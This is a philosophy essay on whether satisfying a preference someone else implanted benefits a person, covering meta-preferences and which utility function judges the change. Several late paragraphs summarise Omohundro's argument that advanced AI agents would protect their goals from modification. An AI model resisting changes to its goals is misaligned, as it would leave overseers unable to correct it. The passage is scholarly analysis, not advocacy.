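# Meta-preferences and the Satisfaction of Imposed Preferences

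## Preferences, utility functions and two ways to satisfy them

Many philosophers and economists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This view faces a problem when someone else has changed her wants. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, describes a hypnotist who makes a person want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*, the medieval French epic. Call her Nora, and suppose the hypnotist works in secret and already has a copy for her. Nora has no interest in the poem on Monday but longs for a copy on Tuesday, and he gives her one that afternoon.

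She now has something she wants, which seems to benefit her. But the want is an imposed preference, one that another person gave her without her consent, and she may well have had a meta-preference (a preference about her own preferences) that nobody do this to her. People who think she gained and people who think the hypnotist violated something of hers often misunderstand each other, because "utility", "satisfied" and "violated" each have more than one meaning.

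### Preferences and their satisfaction

A preference is an evaluation by a particular person, who favours one state of affairs over another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, it is also comparative, unlike notions such as "good" or "desired", which apply to one thing at a time. Philosophers are not strict about this last point. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke writes both of preferring one thing to another and of simply preferring that something be so, and she uses "desire" and "want" for the same attitude. "Nora wants to own the book" can be read, with little loss of meaning, as "Nora prefers owning the book to not owning it".

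There is less agreement about what it is to favour something. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, distinguish theories that appeal to feelings (the thought of the thing would please you) from theories that appeal to action (you would try to get it). The difference matters for Nora. If the hypnotist had only made her hand reach for the book whenever she saw it, few people would think that getting it did her any good, but the question is harder if she longs for it.

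In Zinke's formula, a person's preference that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p*; otherwise it is frustrated. The person's feelings and knowledge make no difference. If the hypnotist had signed the book over to Nora two days before the parcel arrived, the transfer would have immediately satisfied her wish to own a copy, even though she was still pining for one.

It can seem odd to count a want as satisfied when the person never finds out. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood recalls a case of Derek Parfit's in which someone meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wants him to recover, and never hears of him again. If the stranger recovers, the want is satisfied, but Parfit found it implausible that this makes the well-wisher's own life go better. One response is to keep the definition of satisfaction but say that only satisfactions a person is aware of contribute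 to her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her.

### Ranking outcomes with numbers

A utility function *u* assigns a number to every whole outcome, so that *u*(A) > *u*(B) if and only if the person prefers A to B. It represents one person's preferences at one time. Such a function exists only if she can compare any two outcomes and, whenever she likes A at least as well as B and B at least as well as C, she also likes A at least as well as C. Actual people probably fall short of this, and Fehige and Wessels doubt that anyone can even hold an entire possible world in mind to react to it. Talk of "her utility function" is therefore always something of an idealisation.

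The numbers in a utility function may show only the order of someone's preferences, not their strength. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If we know only this order, we can assign Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff the utilities 1, 2 and 3, or equally well 1, 2 and 900.

To find out how far apart the options lie, we can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Bangkok then has the same utility as the lottery, so if we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, Bangkok gets 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If we instead assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok gets 4. The second function is the first multiplied by 4, plus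 1, and it represents the same preferences.

The zero and the unit are thus arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. The ratios between differences stay fixed, so on both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The numbers don't measure whether Nora would be happy in any of these places. Two travellers can share the whole ranking, including lotteries, even if one would love Cardiff and the other would only dislike it less than the alternatives. For the same reason, it would be meaningless to say that hypnosis had raised Nora's utility from 3 to 8, because her new ranking has its own scale and no one has established how it corresponds to the old one.

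Part of the confusion is historical. Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure, and thought that people prefer whatever gives them more of it. In the twentieth century they made preference the basic notion and utility a way of representing it. But the old association persists. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists, and lately philosophers too, use "utility" both for the number that represents a person's preferences and for her good.

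He shows why the two can differ even for someone who cares only about her own good. Suppose the goodness of her day is the number of hours she spends thinking through deep problems in philosophy. If utility, measured by lotteries as above, also measured her good, then one hour for certain would be as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none. Quite plausibly the certain hour is better. Most people also have preferences about things other than their own good, such as their children, justice and traditions they belong to, and all of these go into the ranking.

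### Why people tie welfare to desire

The desire-satisfaction theory is the view that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her desires. Preference utilitarianism is the view that an act is morally good if and only if it maximises the satisfaction of everyone's preferences taken together.

Desire theorists usually give more weight to stronger desires and none to desires for something merely as a means. For example, a skier who wants snow in the mountains only for the sake of her trip gains nothing from the snow if she has had to cancel. On a common view of whole lives, which Dietz quotes from Heathwood's earlier work, one life is better than another for the person who lives it if it has a greater balance of satisfaction over frustration.

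The theory's main attraction is the idea that nothing can be good for a person if she is indifferent to it. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we could benefit someone by giving her things in which she will never take any interest. Fehige and Wessels make a similar point about reasons, using spinach as an example. Popeye likes spinach, so he has a reason to eat some. Mary doesn't like it, and eating it serves no other end of hers, so a conception of reason that required her to eat it would, they argue, be dictatorial. They trace this outlook to respect for people's autonomy. The economist John Harsanyi likewise spoke of a principle of "preference autonomy", on which a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for her.

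Desire theories can also be defended by comparison with their rivals. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good for us, have to explain what would be missing from a life spent in a machine that supplied delightful but illusory experiences. Desire theorists can answer that someone who wants friends doesn't get any in the machine. Nearly everyone wants goods like friendship and knowledge, which some philosophers think benefit us whether we want them or not, and it is far from obvious that they benefit the rare person who truly doesn't want them.

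Nora's case raises a problem for these motives, though. If the theory is appealing because it ties a person's good to what is already hers, a desire that came from a hypnotist seems like the wrong sort of tie. Dietz quotes Connie Rosati, who argues that what people come to care about through hypnosis or indoctrination may be just as alien to them as things they cannot care about at all. Such things don't fit the person, and in Rosati's words "she has been made to fit them". Yet the balance of satisfaction over frustration doesn't take into account where a desire came from, so Nora's longing counts along with her oldest ambitions.

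### Changing the world or changing the preference

When a preference doesn't match the world, one can change either the world or the preference. In Zinke's example, Ann prefers an apple to a banana but has a banana. A well-wisher could get her an apple, or he could let her keep the banana and bring her to prefer it. In both cases Ann ends up with what she prefers.

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world and should change if it doesn't, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire. Dietz suggests that this is why adjusting our desires to what is available can seem like a kind of cheating, the counterpart of changing the facts to make our beliefs true.

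Plain preference utilitarianism has no rule against satisfying people's preferences by changing them, because only the amount of satisfaction matters. In Zinke's second example, Ben is starving, and one could either feed him or try to persuade him that death is appealing. John Rawls had already objected to desire-based theories on these grounds. He thought that anyone who took satisfaction to be all that matters would have to be ready to give up old attachments and loyalties, and adopt new convictions, whenever doing so promised more satisfaction.

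Zinke thinks it would go too far to fix this by insisting on the first direction and saying that only satisfying the preferences people already have is good. If a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons can't improve, her parents would do well to interest her in painting, sport or perhaps punk music. Changing a preference can also help when a couple can afford only one honeymoon and insist on going together, but he wants the sea and she wants the mountains. No outcome can satisfy both preferences, so a friend who wants both people satisfied had better try to change one person's mind.

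These examples are persuasive, but they have two features that Nora's case lacks. They involve ordinary means and an unsatisfied preference that nobody can satisfy by changing the facts. On Monday, Nora had no unsatisfied wish about the poem, and the hypnotist shaped her desire to fit a book he had already wrapped. Still, Zinke's challenge to anyone who would rule out the hypnotist is fair. The idea that it is good to satisfy preferences has some immediate appeal. A preference utilitarian who limits this to preferences people already have is making a further claim and owes a reason for it.

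### What "violated" can mean

Someone who protests that the hypnotist violated Nora's preferences might have any of these in mind:

1. He frustrated a preference of hers. Zinke uses "violate" in this way.
2. He brought about an outcome that ranks lower, on the utility function she had when he acted, than another outcome he could have brought about.
3. He reduced her welfare, so that her life goes less well for her than it would otherwise have gone.
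4. He wronged her, for instance by manipulating her without asking.

From here on, "violating a utility function" means bringing about an outcome that ranks below an available alternative according to the utility function held at the time of the act. This report refers to frustration, loss of welfare and wrongdoing separately, by those names.

The comparison uses only Nora's ranking from before the hypnosis, so the choice of zero and unit can't affect it, and her numbers from before and after don't need to be compared. Whether the earlier ranking deserves this authority, when the act itself replaces it, is in dispute. A violation in this sense also need not be serious. A friend violates Nora's utility function if he brings her second-favourite cake when he could just as easily have brought her favourite.

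Nora's case shows how the meanings differ. As of Monday, she plays the cello most evenings and wants to keep doing so. The hypnosis replaces that wish with a desire for the book, and from Tuesday she reads instead. On Monday she ranks being left alone above being hypnotised and given the book, and she ranks that above being hypnotised and given nothing. So the hypnosis violates her utility function and frustrates her Monday wish to keep playing. The gift on Tuesday violates nothing, since by then the only alternative is to want the book and not have it. Yet her welfare may have gone up. If the new desire is stronger than the old one was, and the book keeps satisfying it for years, her life may well contain a greater balance of satisfaction over frustration than it would have with the cello.

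Now suppose instead that Nora has tried for years to enjoy old poetry, and would prefer being successfully hypnotized, even secretly and without asking for it, to being left alone. Then there is no violation, though the book may still frustrate a small wish, such as keeping a space free on her shelf. The hypnotist, who knew nothing of her hopes and never asked, has arguably still wronged her.

Preferences can also change without a hypnotist. A friend talks about the poem over dinner, without trying to change anyone's tastes, and Nora comes to share his enthusiasm and stops playing the cello. Before dinner, she ranked that outcome below an evening spent talking about something else. The friend has violated her utility function, but hardly anyone would say he wronged her.

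Welfare can also fall without a violation. Imagine that the hypnotist will pay for a children's ward if his experiment succeeds, and that the craving he leaves behind is for first editions Nora can't afford. She might rank this outcome highest for the children's sake, even though her own life will contain much more frustration. Heathwood uses the same point to explain how a desire theorist can allow for self-sacrifice, since the outcome a person most prefers may contain less satisfaction for her than one she rejects.

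## Preferences about one's own preferences

The hypnotist changed what Nora wanted without finding out how she would feel about the change. Her wish to play the cello is a first-order preference, a preference about something other than her own preferences. If she also wants to go on wanting to play, she has a meta-preference, and the hypnotist frustrates that too by removing her interest in the cello.

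Harry Frankfurt, Richard Jeffrey and Amartya Sen all discussed preferences about one's own preferences in the 1970s. Frankfurt was working on free will, Jeffrey on the logic of decision, and Sen on what was wrong with how economists described people.

### Addicts, smokers and rankings of rankings

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt observed that many animals seem to have first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something. Only human beings, he thought, also want to have certain desires and to be without others. He illustrated this with two drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to refrain from taking it, and he wants the second desire to determine what he does. If he takes the drug anyway, he can sensibly say that he did so against his will, although the craving was his. The other addict, whom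 Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel the same conflict but has no preference about which desire he acts on.

Frankfurt was mainly interested in wishes about which desire moves a person to act. He called these second-order volitions, and he thought that someone has free will when she is free to have the will she wants. Nora may wish that nobody tamper with her tastes, which is a more general wish because it concerns what she wants, whether or not she acts on it. Frankfurt (2005) described this wider range of wishes in a later lecture, saying that once we notice what is going on in our own minds, we can approve or disapprove of it, and we may want to remain the sort of person we are or to be different. He thought this ability also has drawbacks, because it divides us inwardly, which makes it harder to act spontaneously and exposes us to psychological disorders.

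It is less obvious how such wishes fit into a ranking of outcomes. Jeffrey proposed a way of writing them down in "Preference among Preferences", which appeared in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). He let the preference relation hold between sentences, including sentences that themselves report preferences. Take a smoker, and let *S* stand for "she smokes", *A* for "she abstains" and "pref" for "she prefers the first to the second". If she smokes unwillingly, both of these are true:

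*S* pref *A*

(*A* pref *S*) pref (*S* pref *A*)

A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining, but also prefer to be someone who would rather abstain. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the first is about whether to smoke and the second is about which preference to have.

Still, one might doubt that a rational person could be in this state. Suppose preferring to abstain matters to her only because it would lead her to abstain. She thinks abstaining is worse than smoking, so she should be glad to have the preference that leads her to smoke. The same reasoning would apply to any preference, so it seems that a rational person must always prefer the preferences she has.

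A smoker can prefer to smoke and also prefer not to have that preference without being confused, because what a person wants is itself part of the outcome. Suppose she assigns 8 to abstaining without a craving, 5 to smoking, and 3 to abstaining with a craving, where only the order of the numbers matters. While she has the craving, she prefers smoking to abstaining. But she would most like to lose the craving and abstain contentedly.

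Nora's utility function ranks whole outcomes, including what she will want in them, so it already covers her meta-preferences. The hypnotist could therefore violate her utility function even if the only thing she disliked about his plan was the change in her tastes.

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, keeps the two kinds of comparison apart by using two utility functions. A person's "limited" preferences rank situations while her type of preferences stays fixed, whereas her "extended" preferences rank combinations of a situation and a type of preferences. (He has in mind the self-interested preferences that she would have after full and well-informed deliberation.) His example is Paul, who has an artist's preferences, type *A*, and could become a banker with a banker's preferences, type *B*. Leaving out some of Voorhoeve's notation,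 we can write:

*u*<sub>A</sub>(struggling artist) > *u*<sub>A</sub>(successful banker)

*v*<sub>A</sub>(struggling artist, *A*) > *v*<sub>A</sub>(successful banker, *B*)

The first line means that Paul, with his present tastes, would rather be a struggling artist than a successful banker. The second means that he would also rather be a struggling artist with his present tastes than a successful banker with a banker's tastes. The second doesn't follow from the first, because another artist might dread working in a bank with an artist's tastes but happily take the job if he would also acquire a banker's tastes. The difference would matter to an artist choosing between art school and a business school that would make him love finance.

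Sen reached a similar view from economics. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he attacked the assumption that people always pursue their own interest. He objected that economists give each person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her views on what should be done and describe what she actually does. Sen wrote that someone with no use for the distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool".

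His remedy was to rank the rankings themselves. Let *X* be the set of actions open to a person, and let *Y* be the set of possible orderings of *X*. With three actions and no ties, *Y* has six members. A metaranking is an ordering of the members of *Y*. For example, one ordering might represent a person's welfare, including the pleasure and pain she takes in other people's fortunes, a second might leave that sympathy out, and a third might describe her actual choices. Under one moral outlook, a more demanding fourth ordering might come first, followed by her actual choices, then her welfare with sympathy, and then her welfare without it. The metaranking describes the outlook more fully than its top ordering alone would, because it also shows how the less moral orderings compare with each other.

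Sen was mostly concerned with moral rankings, but he pointed out that people can also use metarankings to express which tastes they would like to have. He also thought that a metaranking could be incomplete, which seems right for ordinary people. Nora may be sure that she would rather love poetry than gambling, but have no idea whether she would rather love poetry than chess. Sen's device compares entire orderings, while Jeffrey's can deal with one preference at a time.

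### What people can want for their preferences

Some meta-preferences are wishes to acquire a preference. One of Sen's examples is a person who wishes she liked vegetarian food more. She might want the taste as a means to something else, such as better health, or because she thinks it is a better taste to have. In the version of the case where Nora has tried for years to enjoy old poetry, she also has such a wish, and the hypnotist happens to fulfil it.

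Other people want to lose a preference. The unwilling addict is an extreme case, but people can also want to lose a preference that isn't harmful. Voorhoeve describes two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes to the same extent. One would give up his taste for fine dining in exchange for a taste for music, provided he then had enough opportunity to enjoy music. The other would refuse. Both would order the same dishes from any menu, so their orders would not reveal this difference.

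A person can also want to keep a preference. *Hidden Desires* (Yu, 2022), a defence of the desire-satisfaction theory, describes someone whose love of poetry is a large part of how he sees himself. He wants to read poetry and to keep wanting to, because if he lost that desire he would in an important sense no longer be who he is. This differs from resisting a change merely to protect a goal. A campaigner might refuse a pill that would end her concern about poverty simply because she expects to do less for the poor afterwards. If she still refused when someone equally capable would take over her work, that would suggest she also cares about having the concern.

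Someone can also want her preferences to be satisfied, whatever they turn out to be. A student about to move abroad may hope to get what she wants there without knowing what that will be. This wish doesn't favour any particular taste, though it may give her a reason to prefer modest ones, since they are easier to satisfy. Voorhoeve, following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, considers a person who ranks all her present and possible preferences solely by how easily she could satisfy them. He argues that she would lack the attitudes needed for real commitment to any cause, relationship or set of values. If Nora were like this, she would have no complaint about a hypnotist who had the book ready, and might want him to hypnotise her again.

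Finally, people can care about how their preferences change, even when the resulting preferences are the same. Yu asks us to imagine coming to appreciate classical music more and more. You wouldn't be concerned if this happened because friends kept playing it for you, but you would be at least somewhat concerned if a drug you were taking had caused it. Yu adds that most of us would probably rather have a mental illness cured by talk therapy than by pills that alter the brain's chemistry, even if the pills had no side effects. Similarly, Nora could be willing to become a lover of medieval epics by reading one or by listening to a friend argue for their merits, and still object to becoming one through hypnosis.

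Yu leaves open which interventions count as artificial and whether anyone can justify disliking them. Nora might dislike the hypnosis for at least two reasons, which often go together, though a person can have one without the other. She might object to artificial means, in which case she would also object to a pill she chose to take. Or she might object to other people deciding what she will want, in which case she could accept the pill but would resent a skilled advertiser who used only words and pictures.

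A person's meta-preferences can conflict. An addict who wants to lose his craving may hate the thought of a drug that would remove it. He has to decide whether he minds the craving or the drug more, as with any two wishes he can't satisfy together.

### Whether every preference brings a wish to keep it

According to Yu, a change of taste doesn't always frustrate a preference, because people can have a preference without wanting to keep it. You might want to eat potato chips without wanting to keep wanting them. Most small wants seem to be like this. If Nora woke up tomorrow with no interest in the cake she had been looking forward to, she probably wouldn't mind.

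Yu thinks desires that shape a person's identity are different. A lifelong fan of the Boston Red Sox baseball team, whose fandom is a core part of who she is, wants the team to win and wants to keep wanting this. The prospect of losing the desire makes her unhappy, and she avoids things she thinks would extinguish it. Yu supposes that long-held career ambitions are usually desires of this kind too.

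Voorhoeve goes further and treats the wish to keep certain desires as part of being committed to anything. A good friend, for instance, enjoys her friend's company, helps him when he needs it, and is also prepared to take steps to keep up her affection for him. Voorhoeve asks us to imagine someone completely indifferent to his own values and aims. Such a person might pursue one thing for years, but only because nothing had diverted him. He would never act to give his life a direction, and any unity in it would be an accident or a by-product.

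This seems largely right, though committed people may not spend much time thinking about their commitments. A father who loves his daughter thinks about her, and may never have formed any view about his love. On Yu's account of desire, a person wants something if she is disposed to act in ways that she believes will bring it about, or if she is disposed to feel attraction when she thinks of it or revulsion when she thinks of its absence. So if the thought of no longer loving his daughter would horrify the father, he already wants to keep loving her, even if the subject has never come up.

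The same goes for Nora. Like almost everyone, she has no considered view about being hypnotized into liking epic poetry, but it would be odd if that meant she had no preference about it. On Yu's account, if she would have recoiled at the proposal on Monday, she had a preference against it then.

However, we can be too quick to attribute such preferences to people, because their first reactions depend on how the question is worded. Nora might recoil from "a stranger will implant a craving in you" but like the sound of "you will discover a love of medieval poetry", even though both describe the same event. If her reaction depends so much on the description, it is unclear whether she had any settled meta-preference before she was asked. The Red Sox fan is a better example, because her attachment shows in many ways over many years.

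Yu also claims that people tend to have these wishes, and supports this claim largely with examples in which readers are supposed to recognise themselves. These examples are some evidence, but other explanations are possible. A person who prefers talk therapy to pills may not really believe the assurance that the pills have no side effects, or may expect the benefits of therapy to last longer.

Ordinary behaviour reveals little about people's preferences about their own preferences. Sen noted that a person's choices reveal at most the ranking she acts on, so we have to learn about her other rankings from introspection and from what she tells us. Choices that would change a person's tastes, such as Paul's choice of school, are more informative, but they usually change income and friends too. A good survey would ask people how central a given desire is to them, and separately whether they would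 give it up if nothing else in their lives got worse. Yu's view predicts that most refusals would concern central desires, and that hardly anyone would insist on keeping a desire for potato chips.

### Whether higher-order wishes have special authority

When a meta-preference conflicts with a first-order preference, the meta-preference can seem to reflect what the person really wants. We side with the unwilling addict against his craving. By the same reasoning, Nora's wish to remain a cellist would reflect what she really wants, and her new longing for the book would be foreign to her.

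Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) is the usual reference for the objection that higher-order desires have no special authority, since they are themselves only desires. If an addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and also wants the desire to refrain to win, we need some reason to give this third desire authority over the other two rather than count it as one more competing desire. If the reason is that he endorses the third desire in turn, we can ask what gives that endorsement its authority, and so on without end. But if the third desire needs no endorsement, it isn't clear why the craving needed any.

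A woman might love to dance but wish she didn't, because the adults around her in childhood taught her that dancing was shameful. Her wish to lose the desire is of a higher order than the desire itself, but few of us would conclude that the shame reflects who she really is and the love of dancing does not.

Frankfurt replied that the series of endorsements can end without being cut off arbitrarily. Once a person identifies decisively with one of her desires, she has no further question to settle about whether she wants to want it. In later work he put more weight on wholeheartedness. Someone is wholehearted about a desire if she isn't divided about it and, having considered the matter, has no wish to change. This is an improvement because a desire's authority no longer comes merely from its place in the hierarchy. The woman who loves to dance is divided, so her shame doesn't settle which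 of her desires has authority. But it is still hard to explain why being undivided should give a desire authority, since people can be wholehearted about things they have never examined properly.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates the question of whether someone is morally responsible for an attitude from the question of what makes it truly hers. One answer to the second question could be that she has the right kind of control over it. But a desire may also be truly hers because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, even if she never freely adopted it. The two questions coincide in the case of the unwilling addict, who isn't responsible for taking the drug and also suffers from a kind of inner unfreedom.

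They may differ in Nora's case. She isn't responsible for acquiring the longing, and on Tuesday it has no connection with anything else she cares about. Ten years later, she may have learned Old French for the poem and made most of her friends through it. On the second sort of answer, the longing could by then be as much hers as the cello ever was, though its origin hasn't changed.

Someone can object to the hypnosis on Nora's behalf without showing that her wish to stay as she is has special authority. They can count the wish as one of the things she cares about, with whatever strength it has. Other things can then outweigh it, as the promise of a children's ward might. They need to show special authority only if they claim that her wish should prevail however weak it is and however much she would gain from the change.

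## Which utility function judges an imposed preference

If Nora's wish to stay as she is counts among the things she cares about, it has a place in the utility function she had on Monday. By Tuesday she has a different function, and the wish is gone from it. People who say that the hypnotist violated her utility function are relying on the one from Monday. Their argument has three premises:

1. A utility function ranks whole outcomes, including outcomes in which someone has replaced the person's preferences.
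2. The function Nora had when the hypnotist acted ranks the outcome with the hypnosis below the outcome without it.
3. An act violates a utility function if it brings about an outcome that the function ranks below an available alternative.

It follows that the hypnosis violated Nora's utility function, however well the world satisfies her new preferences.

Suppose the two functions assign these numbers:

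| | No hypnosis; she plays the cello | Hypnosis; she reads the book |
|---|---|---|
| Monday function | 10 | 2 |
| Tuesday function | 1 | 20 |

Comparing the sizes of the numbers doesn't settle the matter, because each function has its own arbitrary unit. Nora would have had 10 on the Monday function and now has 20 on the Tuesday function, but that doesn't show she is better off. Nor does the fact that she lost 8 on the first and gained 19 on the second. We could just as well divide both numbers in the Tuesday row by 10, which gives 0.1 and 2. In the original table, the columns add up to 22 for the hypnosis and 11 for leaving her alone. After the division, they add up to 4 and 10.1. These sums mean nothing until someone has justified a common scale for the two functions, which is a hard problem.

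The 2 also takes Nora's enjoyment of the book into account, because her years of contented reading are part of the outcome that the Monday function ranks. If she cares on Monday about being content later, that has already raised the number, perhaps from 0 to 2.

This also limits the phrase "however well". The hypnotist might offer a much richer life with the poem, full of travel and new friends, and on Monday Nora might rank that life above her evenings with the cello. He would then violate nothing by bringing it about. But a high value on the Tuesday function alone would not excuse him, because the Monday function would still assign 2 even if the 20 were 2,000.

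### Ranking a self one has never been

People can have preferences about a future in which they no longer have those preferences. Duncan Macintosh argues in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993) that denying this would make nonsense of wills and life insurance. A mother who buys life insurance wants her family to have money after her death, when she will have no preferences at all. If wanting something always included wanting to still want it when it happened, she would want to be dead and alive at once. But her preference makes sense, and it explains why she buys the insurance. In the same way, Nora can rank a future in which the cello means nothing to her.

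It doesn't follow that she has ranked it. Many people have no settled view about how good it would be to have very different tastes. If Nora had no preference between the two outcomes on Monday, neither ranked below the other, so the hypnotist didn't violate her utility function.

The argument only requires Nora to rank two outcomes, though, not all her possible selves. Even if she has no opinion about loving epic poetry itself, she may have firm opinions about what would come with it, such as leaving her string quartet two weeks before a concert. Gaps in people's rankings matter most when a change of taste would leave the rest of their lives unchanged.

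### When a person has reason to want the change

Nora's Monday function might also have ranked the hypnosis higher, as it did in the version of the case where she wanted the new taste and had tried for years to enjoy old poetry. Macintosh, however, is interested in people who have reason to change a preference even though they see nothing attractive in the new one.

In one of Macintosh's examples, you want as many of my marbles as possible. I am tired of guarding them, so I offer you five on condition that you come to want exactly five. If you refuse, you get none. Judged by your present preference for as many marbles as possible, five is better than none, so you should give up that preference. Macintosh generalises this test, holding that a set of preferences is rational to hold only if holding a different set would not be more likely to bring about what the present set favours. He uses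 the same reasoning on the toxin puzzle, in which you will receive a million dollars tonight if by tonight you want to drink a nauseating poison tomorrow. You only have to want to drink it, not actually drink it, and if a pill or a hypnotist could make you want to, he thinks you should consider it.

In a second, harder version of the marbles case, I will give you five marbles only if you come to hate marbles, and I will then force them on you. Your old utility function assigns each outcome the number of marbles you have, so accepting gets 5 and refusing gets 0. Your new function assigns the negative of that number, so accepting gets −5 and refusing still gets 0. You can foresee that you will end up with marbles you don't want. Macintosh still thinks you should accept, because a rational choice serves the preferences you have when you choose.

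This case reverses Nora's. The old function ranks the change higher, but the new preference is certain to be frustrated. If a well-meaning friend secretly arranged the change for you, he would be acting in line with your old utility function but would leave you surrounded by objects you hate. It is hard to believe that the old function is the only thing a friend ought to consider.

Similar exceptions turn up in writing about artificial agents. In the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that such agents will generally protect their utility functions, but he lists three circumstances in which they would not. In the first, an agent has a peculiar utility function that values the time during which the function stored in the agent has the value zero. In the second, storing the function takes up so much memory that deleting part of it is worthwhile. In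 the third, an agent adds a desire for costly revenge and lets its enemies see it, so that they don't attack. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives an example with two buttons. An agent's only goal is to push the left button as many times as possible, but pushing it replaces that goal with the goal of pushing the right button, so the agent can't pursue its goal without changing it.

Agents can also accept a change because the alternative is worse. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) mentions a very poor system that takes payment to promote a marketer's products, and defeated military systems that would rather keep some of their original goals than be completely destroyed. Accepting new goals may be the best option left for the loser in a war, but the victor could have left the loser alone, which the loser would have preferred. Since the victor imposes the change, the relevant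 alternatives are those available to the victor. The imposition can therefore violate the loser's utility function even though the loser agreed to it.

Finally, a meta-preference can remove a reason to change. Macintosh notes that if you want your preferences to stay the same at least as strongly as you want anything else, changing them will no longer be the best way to get what you want. A collector who cares that much about remaining greedy for marbles should turn down the five, but if he cares only a little, he should probably take them.

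### Judging by the function she has later

The argument's last premise is a definition, so disputing its truth achieves little. A critic can instead accept that the hypnotist violated Nora's utility function but deny that this matters much. As the earlier sections showed, her life may still go better for her. On this rival view, the utility function that counts is the one she has when the preference is satisfied, and she wants the book by the time it arrives on Tuesday afternoon.

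Ordinary cases give this some support. Macintosh imagines inheriting his uncle's baseball cards as an adult, after wanting them only as a child. Getting them now does him no good. Preferences a person no longer holds raise further questions, but what she wants when she receives a gift seems especially relevant to whether it is good for her.

Macintosh compares three aims that a rational person might have, and they give different advice to Nora if someone openly offers her the hypnosis on Monday:

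- She might aim at whatever she now prefers, whether or not she will still prefer it later. She should then refuse, since she prefers to go on playing the cello.
- She might aim to have things while she wants them, and give her future wants the same standing as her present ones. The years of satisfied reading then count in favour of the hypnosis, and she may have reason to accept.
- She might aim to have the things she wants now, but only as long as she still wants them. She should refuse again, because the hypnosis would end her wish to play and the new wish to read wouldn't count.

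Macintosh defends the first aim. Suppose you now want to spend your money on films and know that at fifty you will wish you had bought a house. He argues that you can't choose by both preferences, because you would have to prefer the films to the house and the house to the films. But you could give each preference some weight and arrive at a single ranking, as a couple can when they disagree about a holiday. To decide the weights, however, you would have to compare the strength of a present want with that of a future one, and Macintosh is right that this is like comparing the wants of two different people.

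His other argument is more persuasive. The mother who buys life insurance wants her family to have an income after her death, but she will no longer want it by the time they receive it. If the only rational aim were to have things while one wants them, it would be irrational for her to care about that income for its own sake. It isn't irrational, so people can reasonably judge a future by their present preferences.

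The rival view has a special difficulty with imposed preferences, because the hypnotist decides what the later function will be. Suppose he could have made Nora love stamp catalogues or blank walls instead, and could have provided plenty of either. Whichever he picked, the function she then had would rank her new life above the others. If he left her alone, she would still have the Monday function, which gives 10 to the life without hypnosis and 2 to the life with it. Every option, including doing nothing, ranks highest by the function she would have afterwards, so the rule "judge by the later function" gives him no way to choose. He could ask which option would satisfy her most, but that again requires a common scale.

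The rival view avoids this difficulty if it is a view about what is good for Nora on Tuesday. Having the book may well be good for her, given that she now wants it, and by making her want it, he may also have brought about an outcome she ranked lower. The disagreement is then about how much weight the Monday ranking should have when someone decides whether to make the change.

Macintosh also suggests that a forced change might not benefit the person at all, because it might replace her with someone else. He takes a person to be a psychology that updates itself through reasoning, so someone can change a great deal and remain who she is. In his example, Christ wants as little harm as possible and faces an enemy who will attack unless Christ would retaliate. Christ could reason his way into the vengeful preferences of Dr Strangelove, since having them would prevent the attack, and he would still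 be Christ. But if someone wiped his brain against his will and rebuilt it with those preferences, Macintosh thinks the result would be another person. If that were true of Nora, somebody else would have the satisfactions after Monday. It probably isn't, since a new taste for one poem leaves nearly all of her psychology alone, and Macintosh accepts that a mild departure from rationality doesn't end a person's existence. The claim would be more plausible if a hypnotist replaced everything she cared about.

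### Changes that cost an existing goal

Imagine a pill that makes Nora look forward to dying and then kills her. The pill would completely satisfy the preference it created. But on Monday she wants to play in the concert, see her sister and learn the Bach suites, and if she takes the pill she will do none of these. To explain why she would refuse, we only need to suppose that she wants things she can't have once she is dead, not that she has any view about her own preferences.

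Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that nearly all advanced artificial systems would protect their utility functions from modification, because an agent is more likely to get what it wants if it keeps trying to get it. His example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would start working against its original goal. The agent has a reason to avoid the change because it cares about books, even if it doesn't care about its own goals for their own sake.

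Now suppose the hypnotist gives Nora a fondness for old maps and hangs one on her wall, and she still plays the cello as much, keeps her friends, and achieves every goal she had on Monday. If she had no meta-preferences, meaning preferences about what she wants or how she comes to want it, the Monday function might assign 10 to both outcomes, and there would be no violation. It could rank the hypnosis lower only if she had a meta-preference, such as a wish that nobody meddle with her tastes, in which case it might assign the hypnosis 9.

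We can put the difference in symbols. Write an outcome as a pair (*w*, *p*), where *p* covers what Nora wants and how she came to want it, and *w* covers everything else. Let *w*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> describe her life without the hypnosis, and *w*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> her life with it. The hypnosis violates her Monday function *u* if

*u*(*w*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>1</sub>) < *u*(*w*<sub>0</sub>, *p*<sub>0</sub>).

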